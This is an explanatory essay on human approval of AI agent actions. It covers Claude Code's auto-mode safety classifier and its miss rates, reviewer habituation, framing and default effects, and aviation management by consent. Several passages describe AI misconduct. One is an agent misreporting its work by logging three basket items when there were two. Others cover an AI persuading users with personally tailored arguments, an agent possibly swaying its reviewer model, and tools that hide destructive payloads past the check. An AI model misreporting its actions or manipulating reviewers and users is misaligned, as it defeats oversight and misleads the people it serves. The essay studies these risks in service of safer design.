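Adding the testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, because the testers refused just 5% of the commands it missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The missed commands may have been harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked the same share throughout. The decline is consistent with habituation, but tiredness or a long run of harmless requests could also cause it. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group, or whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If slower or more careful testers saw fewer prompts, differences between testers would explain some of the decline.

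However, repetition within the session cannot explain most of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. They may have brought the habit of clicking "Allow" from their jobs, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a computer that wasn't theirs.

#### Would people protect their own files better?

Earlier research on browser warnings gives some reason to think that people are less careful in tests when they have nothing of their own at risk. In a 2007 experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those logging in to their own accounts. In another study, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory setting had made them more willing to click through. Anthropic's testers had no files or employer to protect, but they knew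 that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept approving actions by hand may have done so because their work was riskier. The sample also excluded unflagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

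Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if customers let it work longer without stopping. The company says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepts that constant confirmation makes people careless. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent evidence that it can resist attacks.

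#### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic suggests that an approval rate this high means many users are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the rate would also be high if few requests were unwanted. If one request in 1,000 is unwanted, a reviewer who never makes a mistake approves 99.9% of requests, which is a higher rate than that of Claude Code users.

Surveys are better evidence of inattention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, which suggests that care with code did not reliably extend to actions. Developers who knew of a security incident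 or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and respondents reported their own habits.

Someone can also read a request closely and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users allowed actions automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information, because it showed a command but not its effect on their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

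*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also concludes that a system should not treat repeated approvals as proof that the user wants the same action allowed in future. The user may have approved out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure, and the system could turn those approvals into a permanent policy.

#### Counting false alarms

A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in Anthropic's experiment, so comparing people with software also requires knowing how often each stops a harmless action. Anthropic does not report this rate for the testers.

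Several of its figures can be combined to estimate roughly how well people and the automated check distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. If nearly all ordinary requests are harmless, users approve about 97% of sound actions, while the testers approved 86.4% of dangerous ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8 and a criterion (c) of about −1.5, which describe a reviewer who leans heavily towards yes and is not good at telling safe actions from dangerous ones. In an earlier test, the automated check allowed 99.6% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work at Anthropic, and in the tester study it allowed 11% of dangerous ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.9. These numbers mix different people, commands and versions of the software, so they are only an illustration, but a difference in strictness alone cannot explain so wide a gap. The check was probably much better than the testers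 at recognising danger in clearly dangerous commands.

### How the automated check copes with unclear cases

Auto mode reviews only some of the agent's actions. In the original design, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, went ahead without review, as did edits inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands, went to a language model for review. This reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results it received. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve an action. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

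The model first applies a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, then uses a slower step to reconsider whatever the filter blocked. In Anthropic's tests, the second step cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" some code changes, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite their history.

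Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in April in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests in which the user's goal is clear but the permitted scope or the risk is not. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode did not check.

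The check did little better on the 160 actions it examined. It allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and 68.1% of the authorised ones, so it was about as likely to approve an action whether or not the user had authorised it, and its d′ was roughly zero. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. They also tested the version from before August. Anthropic later gave the check more information about the files and accounts it protects. The share of artificial attacks it missed in tests with the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

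AmPermBench had no human reviewer, so its results don't show whether a person would have done better. If the user is paying attention, she has an advantage over the software because she knows what she meant by "clean up". Unclear permission may therefore be one of the better reasons to ask her.

Neither a person nor a model can judge a command well if the harm is inside a program that the command starts. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files using a second, malicious package. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem with 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks without any approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 19.7% and 14.8%. The study used another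 company's model in place of Anthropic's, so it tested the design more than the product.

One system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model reads a short report of what changed, and the system then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. This reduced harm to 7.8% of the tasks with hidden dangers, and the system wrongly blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Without the report, the same model wrongly blocked 61.8% of those harmless tasks. Much of what looks like poor judgement in a reviewer may therefore come from missing information. The method can't cover emails or payments, because nobody can undo them once they are sent.

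### When a request is worth the interruption

A request prevents a loss only if the action is unwanted and the reviewer notices. Let p be the chance that the action is unwanted, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c the cost of interrupting her. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L × d > c

Suppose a command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £10,000 of damage, and asking a programmer to approve it costs £1 of her time. If she catches 17% of dangerous commands, as the testers did early in a session, each request prevents an average of £1.70 of damage. If she catches 5%, it prevents only £0.50. The requests break even if she catches 10%.

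The approach comes from Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz built LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. It estimated how likely the person was to want this, then compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking, and going ahead. The comparison gave two thresholds for that likelihood. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. LookOut's users could be expected to know whether they wanted a meeting in their calendar, but a permission prompt also relies on the reviewer to notice a danger, which is why the inequality includes d.

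The inequality leaves out wrong refusals. If an alert reviewer also refuses 3% of harmless commands, and each refusal wastes £20 of work, that costs about £0.60 per request. The benefit of asking her falls from £1.70 to £1.10, barely more than the interruption costs. The inequality also assumes that the only alternative to asking is to run the command. If the command would save less than the £10 of damage it causes on average, the agent should not run it.

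#### Each request makes the next one weaker

The £1 also excludes each request's effect on the reviewer's attention to later ones. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session. Ten of them each have a 1 in 200 chance of causing £10,000 of damage, and the other 90 each have a 1 in 2,000 chance. The expected loss is £500 from the ten riskier actions and £450 from the rest. Suppose also that the reviewer's detection rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 requests and then stays at 5%.

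| Policy | Average detection rate | Loss prevented | Cost of interruptions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 100 actions | 8% | £76 | £100 | −£24 |
| Ask about the 10 risky ones | 16% | £80 | £10 | £70 |

Asking about a tenth of the actions prevents slightly more damage, because the reviewer is still alert when she reaches the risky ones. The rarity effect would probably widen the gap, since a larger share of the requests she sees would be harmful. Both benefits depend on the agent correctly identifying the ten risky actions. If it chose ten at random, asking would prevent only about £15 of damage.

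Recent research on agents builds on the same trade-off. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or ask a person for it. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of searches have failed, and that number rises with the penalty the model assigns to a question. In one example, the agent asks at once when the penalty is up to 1.5 units, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) subtracts a penalty for using the user's attention from the value of the completed task. Because people value their attention differently, it also calculates how highly a user must value their attention before they should switch to an agent that asks less.

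*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that when an agent had made an error, people typically read through its history from the beginning, worked out what had gone wrong, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. Waiting until the end to check therefore increases the loss L, because more work comes to depend on a mistake. But one participant said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

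More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on similar advice after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They recommend matching human checks to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Reversibility matters because it reduces the loss, L. Reliability reduces the probability of that loss, p, but this may not be enough to justify relaxing approval when L is very large. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing £1 million of damage, its expected loss is £100, so asking about it is worth £5 even if the reviewer catches only 5% of harmful actions.

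An automated check makes human review less worthwhile for the actions it allows. If it stops 89% of unwanted commands, the chance that an allowed command is unwanted falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. If the reviewer catches 5% of the unwanted commands that remain, a £1 interruption is worthwhile only when the possible loss is above roughly £180,000. Few commands on a programmer's own laptop could do that much damage, but one that deletes a company's customer database might. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

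## How the wording and layout of a request change the answer

Fewer requests would leave the traveller more attention for each one, but even someone who reads a request closely may answer it differently when only the wording or the buttons change. Psychologists have studied this mostly by giving people written choices between two risky options, beginning with a problem about an epidemic.

### Gains, losses and the disease problem

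In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
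|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The programmes are the same in both rows. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600, and 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths.

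The wording also affects which reasons people think of. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (Wall, Crookes and colleagues, 2020), people who read about gains listed arguments for the certain option earlier and more often than people who read about losses. This resembles the one-sided recall that Strack and Mussweiler proposed for anchoring. If the same happens with approvals, a reviewer asked to write down her reasons may list only those that the request brought to mind.

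The effect has been replicated, at about half its original size. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people. They found a Cohen's d (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study. That corresponds to a gap of somewhat under 30 percentage points, down from 50 in the original. The difference was statistically significant in 86% of the samples.

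The framing effect does not always appear. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) asked 1,000 Americans during the 2020 pandemic to choose between two ways of loosening restrictions. The wording shifted their choices by only about 5 points, which could be chance. Most of the other pandemic replications that Gaines collected found effects at least as large as Klein's, though none was as large as the original.

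A long-standing objection is that "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so readers may not take the two versions to mean the same thing. DeKay (2026) tested this in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between fully described options. Incomplete descriptions explained part of the framing effect, but some of it remained when the descriptions were complete.

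A coding agent that had damaged 600 files could present almost the same choice, between restoring 200 for certain and trying a repair with a one-in-three chance of recovering all of them. But most approval requests describe a single plan, so they are closer to attribute framing, in which people evaluate one thing described in positive or negative terms. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which people rated ground beef as leaner when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was described as "15% fat". Each person saw both descriptions, and 45% still gave different ratings.

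People can also find the same reduction in risk more attractive when it is described as removing one danger completely. Tversky and Kahneman mention an unpublished study of a vaccine that would cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it more when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as working in half of cases. The phrase "no risk to your source files" may make a request attractive for the same reason, even if most of the danger is to a database that the request doesn't mention.

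### One action or a whole plan

In Anthropic's figures, people rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, which shows how much answers can vary with the size of the request. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, particularly since plans come up less often and people should be less habituated to approving them. But several other explanations would also account for the gap.

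A user may reject plans more often than single commands simply because a plan contains many decisions, and she may reject the whole plan if she dislikes any of them. If she had a 3% chance of objecting to each decision, independently of the others, she would reject a plan with 16 decisions 39% of the time, because 1 − 0.97^16 is about 0.39. This would happen even if she gave the plan no more attention than a single command.

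Plans may also be wrong more often, because an agent writes a plan when it has the least information about what the user wants, while many of its later requests carry out steps the user has already accepted. Plans are easier to judge as well. A programmer can tell at once that she didn't want a new login page but may have no idea what a long shell command will do. She may also reject a plan simply to ask for changes before work begins, whereas refusing a command interrupts work already under way.

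Anthropic did not test these explanations against each other. A researcher could do so by planting the same flaw in a plan for some users and in a single request for others, then comparing how many in each group caught it. Users would need to be assigned at random because those who ask for plans may already be more careful.

There is better experimental evidence that people miss problems when they decide things one at a time, although it comes from gambles. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two choices on the same page and told them to look at both before answering:

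- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most students (73%) took the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case, but only 3% chose it. When another 86 students saw the two combinations already added up, all 86 chose the better one.

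The traveller could make a similar mistake if she approved each booking separately. A cheap flight that lands at midnight is reasonable on its own, and so is a cheap hotel that she can reach only by train, but the last train leaves at eleven. She would be more likely to notice the conflict if she saw the whole plan. However, she could also miss a harmful item among the good ones in a plan, so an assistant might do best to show her the whole trip and let her refuse parts of it.

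### Buttons, ticked boxes and defaults

A request can favour one answer before the person has read it. One option may be a brightly coloured button and the other a small grey link, the Enter key may select "Approve", or a "Don't ask me again" box may already be ticked.

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who were assumed not to be donors and had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. The share was 82% among those who were assumed to be donors and had to opt out, and 79% among those who had to choose with no default. A default can work by saving effort, by looking like a recommendation, or by making the other answer feel like giving something up. Changing the answer took only one click in this experiment, so saving effort probably wasn't the main reason.

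Cookie notices, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, are closer to approval requests. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested eight common designs on 40 people as they browsed. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the notice blocked the page or appeared as a banner.

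For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues ran experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people accepted tracking when given a single yes-or-no choice than when asked to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and preselected boxes also strongly affected people's choices. The researchers concluded that if sites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to third-party cookies.

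These effects are much larger than the one Beck and colleagues found when they made people type a correction in order to reject an AI's figure. The difference may come from how much people care about the choice. Someone who opens a news site wants to read an article and will press whatever removes the notice. A traveller about to spend 400 euros has more reason to look for the small grey link, but by her fiftieth permission prompt she may act more like the news reader.

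Such designs may also have smaller effects than published studies suggest. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) found that nudges, small changes meant to steer behaviour, raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic papers but only 1.4 points in trials by two American nudge units. However, the units mostly tested letters and reminders and seldom changed a default.

The verb in an approval prompt can also affect the answer. Klein and colleagues describe a 1941 survey in which 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% of those asked instead whether it should forbid them said yes. The two answers have the same effect, yet people were more willing to withhold permission than to impose a ban. A prompt that asks "Allow this command?" might therefore get more refusals than one that asks "Block this command?", though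 a survey about free speech is weak evidence for that.

### Advice or information

An approval request can lead with a recommendation or with the facts behind it. Designers of cockpit displays have the same choice. A command display shows the pilot what to do, while a status display shows the state of the aircraft and leaves the pilot to decide how to respond.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared status and command displays for pilots flying in icing conditions. Icing is a hard test of such aids because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can each cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. After a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, which can make a tail stall worse. In the study, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches, nine with a status display, nine with a command display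 and nine with neither. The aid was sometimes wrong, and some kinds of icing were unfamiliar to the pilots.

Status and command displays both helped pilots when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the harm was greatest with command displays and unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

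That advice may be too strict where time is short. A correct command could save a pilot several seconds of working out what to do. Let p be the share of cases in which the aid is right, G the extra benefit of a command over a status display when it is right, and H the extra harm when it is wrong. The command display is better when

p × G > (1 − p) × H

If H is 20 times G, the aid has to be right more than about 95% of the time for commands to be better than the status display. If commands bring no extra benefit, G is zero and the status display is better at any reliability below 100%.

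The traveller usually has more than a few seconds to decide, which favours giving her information. "Approve the 6:40 flight?" gives her little to check. "Meeting: Thursday, 10:00, from your calendar. This flight lands at 8:50" shows her which date the assistant used and where that date came from, so she may remember that the client has moved the meeting. But a status display can also be wrong. If the assistant never opened the client's email, it will still present Thursday as a fact, and the pilots' results suggest that she would be worse off believing it than having no assistant. The study had only nine pilots in each group, so it is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

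### How an agent accounts for its work

Agents often work through dozens of steps before they ask for a decision, so the person also needs some account of what happened. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested different accounts in three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and were somewhat familiar with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and lists its actions with summaries and screenshots.

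In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its answers. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in an online shopping basket. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket held two.

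The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' comments are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can clearly show that an agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order, but it can easily leave out that the agent misread one of them.

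For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with a version of the existing one. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d for small samples.

| | Existing display | New display | g (95% confidence interval) |
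|---|---|---|---|
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the difference arose because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The new display helped people find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them.

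The change in confidence may matter more. With the existing display, people who accepted an answer were much less confident when it was wrong (3.64) than when it was right (5.05). A company could have used that doubt to decide which approvals needed a second look. With the new display, confidence was about the same whether the answer was wrong (4.82) or right (4.71). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements caused this. They wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it had not.

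#### What 12 people can show

A study of this size can show that a problem exists. If three of six people overlook an invented price, the display allows that mistake, and their comments may explain why. The study can also detect very large effects, but it can't show that a display makes no difference to accuracy. Even if the 24 judgements of wrong answers in each condition had come from 24 different people, the new display would have had to raise the catch rate from 54% to about 89% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A rise to 70% would be worthwhile, but this study would probably have missed it.

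The intervals in the table for time and accuracy include zero. The interval for confidence only just excludes it, and the study made about a dozen such comparisons, so the rise in confidence is a good reason to run a larger experiment but not yet a finding that designers can rely on.

### Arguments fitted to the person

An assistant that has information about its user can choose the arguments most likely to appeal to her. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested how much this changes decisions among 240 people who had invested in shares. Participants ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI, and then ranked them again. The researchers chose real companies that people could reasonably rank in any order.

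The researchers assigned the AI one of six possible rankings to argue for, in advance and without regard to the participant's views. For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age, income or household. The evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same.

Of the 120 people who heard personal arguments, 71 (59.2%) changed their ranking, compared with 42 of the 120 (35.0%) who heard general ones. The personal group also ended up closer to the AI's ranking on average. The two groups did not differ detectably in seven ratings of the AI, including its trustworthiness, its intelligence and whether its advice was right. But people who heard personal arguments reported feeling more influenced (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46). A company that surveyed only users' trust in its assistant would therefore have missed the change, but it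 might have detected it by asking about influence.

Rahman and colleagues separately varied whether the AI matched its tone to the participant's personality. More people changed their ranking when the tone matched (53.3% versus 40.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The AI's ranking had nothing to do with the participant, so the personal details gave no reason to prefer it. This makes it clearer evidence of persuasion than ordinary use could provide, where personal details can be relevant. A travel assistant that has been told about its user's bad knee has good reason to suggest an aisle seat and to mention the knee. The problem arises when it chooses a flight for some other reason, such as price, and then searches her history for facts that make the flight sound right for her.

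The experiment doesn't show that anyone decided badly, since there was no correct ranking, and nobody invested real money. One result also suggests a limit to the effect. Personal arguments changed how participants ranked the companies, but made no measurable difference to how likely they said they were to invest. Those ratings moved towards the AI's favourite and away from its last choice by almost the same amount whether the arguments were personal or not (27.6 and 27.4 points, out of a possible 200).

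### What neutral wording can and cannot do

Designers cannot write a request with no frame, because any request has to count either successes or failures, mention something first and put some button on the left. Adding the opposite frame does not necessarily cancel the first. Gaines told a third group of participants both the number of deaths and the number of lives saved. If the two frames had cancelled out, this group should have chosen the certain option at a rate between those of the other two groups, but it chose that option more often than either.

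Neutral wording can also remove useful information. McKenzie and colleagues argue that responding to a frame is often reasonable, because people's choice of words reflects what they think. In one experiment they describe, participants reporting a research team's record to a manager were more likely to mention its successes when the team was strong than when it was weak. A manager who hears about 30 successes in 50 projects, instead of 20 failures, therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team.

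Whether this applies to software depends on where the words come from. If a developer wrote "19 in 20 passengers make this connection" into a template for every trip, the traveller can learn nothing about her own trip from the positive wording, although she may take it as encouragement. If a language model chooses the words each time, they might reflect its assessment of the connection or training that rewarded it for getting approvals, and she can't tell which. It would be safer for the assistant to give its opinion in a separate sentence, such as "I think 45 minutes is too short", and to describe every flight in the same format.

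Some parts of a request are easier than others to make neutral. Both buttons can be the same size and one click away, with neither preselected. Johnson and Goldstein's third group, which had no default, shows why removing the preselection is informative. In that group 79% agreed to donate, close to the result when people had to opt out, which suggests that the opt-in form had understated people's willingness to donate. Without that group, nobody could have told which default was closer to what people chose for themselves.

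Companies can also measure the effect of wording by randomly giving reviewers different versions of the same request. Suppose 90% of travellers approve a connection when told that 19 in 20 passengers make it, but only 75% approve when told that 1 in 20 misses it. About 15 approvals in every 100 then depend on the wording. The comparison doesn't show which version leads to better decisions.

Even with balanced wording, the reviewer can only answer yes or no. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, four of the 12 participants said they wanted to suggest a different action when the agent called them back to approve one.

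## Why approval feels like control, and who answers for it

People often prefer answering yes or no to having no say, even when they would like to do more. In debriefings after NASA tests of automated air traffic control, Ligda, Johnson and colleagues found that pilots were comfortable reviewing and changing the computer's solutions to conflicts between aircraft before they took effect. They were less comfortable when no pilot or controller reviewed the solutions.

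Comfort of this kind is evidence that reviewers feel in control. Their actual influence is the difference they make to the outcome, such as the share of harmful actions a system stops with them minus the share it would stop without them. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers would have raised that share by 13.6 percentage points as the only safeguard, but by only 0.6 points alongside the automated check. They had the same buttons either way and might well have felt equally in charge. Reviewers may even feel more in control while their influence stays the same, as when a new display made people more confident about errors they had missed.

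### Pilots who want to be asked

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots. Those who strongly preferred management by consent most often gave control as their reason. Automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots at some point, and many said it was too easy to override, too hard, or both. Olson reports that more than three-quarters of the problems they had with overriding it involved reprogramming the system rather than taking manual control.

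Pilots who have been surprised by automation have good reason to want a say before it acts. But they were usually surprised because they hadn't understood what the system was about to do, and they would need to understand that to give useful consent. Pilots' preference also shifted from management by consent towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was heavy, or the task was not critical.

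### When consent breaks down

Olson and Sarter's *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001) tested whether pilots notice when they should refuse. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Each descent contained a different conflict that called for the pilot to refuse the proposed action or step in.

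The conflicts were of two kinds, which Olson and Sarter (1999) had defined earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an undesirable way.

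Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst of all when the automation did more than they expected. In Olson's example from the 757, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent, because its designers assumed that a new runway would often mean landing from the opposite direction. If the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the limits still apply. Pilots tend to check what they expect to change, so they often don't notice the deletion. Similarly, a traveller who approves a later flight might check the new departure time but not whether the assistant has also cancelled her first night's hotel.

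Display design mattered too. The researchers varied whether clearances appeared as text or graphics, and they attributed the missed conflicts partly to poor feedback from the automation. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. When clearances loaded automatically into the flight computer, pilots were also less aware of their current altitude, which made them less likely to notice an impossible instruction to "descend". When the aircraft climbed instead, some tried to diagnose a faulty autopilot.

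In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that poor detection was associated with high trust in air traffic control and with low trust in automation. The first result makes sense, because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second is harder to explain. One guess is that pilots who distrust automation use it less and so know less about how it behaves.

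The 2001 experiment shows that experienced professionals can consent to an action without knowing what it will do. It can't show how often consent fails on ordinary flights, because every descent in the experiment contained a conflict.

### Waiting for an exception

Management by exception spares people from answering routine requests, which leaves them more attention for the one aircraft in trouble, and pilots said they preferred it during busy periods. But it is hard to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods watched four controllers, a dispatcher and a pilot struggle with that decision in a simulated emergency.

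Two streams of traffic were crossing. One aircraft reported that it was starting to climb, then lost its radio and stopped transmitting its altitude. Nobody knew how high it would go, or whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base.

One controller wanted to take control of all the approaching aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a scramble and might use twice the space the aircraft needed. The group then considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre, but a busy controller could not have dealt with so many messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft would have left two sets of rules in the same airspace. Pilots would have learned little from a general warning, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

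The group had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take from each. These decisions depended on one another, because acting early meant restricting every aircraft the problem might affect, while waiting left time to help only a few, by taking almost complete control of them.

Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene. After a late rescue that felt like a close call, they are likely to step in sooner. But when they step in early, they can't see whether they needed to, so they may gradually go back to waiting longer, until they have another close call.

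Dekker and Woods would rather have automation show that a task is getting harder well before the automation reaches its limit. Olson describes a case where this might have helped. After an engine failure on a China Airlines Boeing 747, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, but the displays did not make this obvious. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, they were unprepared for the force required, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

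The air traffic study had only six participants, who worked from static displays with no time limit, so it is better evidence of the choices controllers would face than of how often they would choose badly.

### The illusion of control and its critics

Psychology has a well-known explanation for why a person might feel in control without having much influence. In 1975, Ellen Langer proposed that people expect to succeed at games of chance more often than the odds justify, and called this the illusion of control. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets and Langer offered to buy them back before the draw. The 27 people who had chosen their own ticket asked for $8.67 on average, while the 26 who had been handed one asked for $1.96.

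Later experiments give little support for the inference that pressing "Approve" could also make people overrate their influence. Robert Ladouceur's team struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coin tosses and dice. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post about another four attempts to replicate her findings, concludes that the effect is less robust than her paper implied.

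The largest test is by Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), who ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In the first seven, people who picked their own lottery numbers or colours felt no more likely to win than people who had them assigned, and they did not bet more. People in Langer's study may have had other reasons for the prices they asked, such as liking the football player on their ticket or fearing they would regret selling a ticket that then won.

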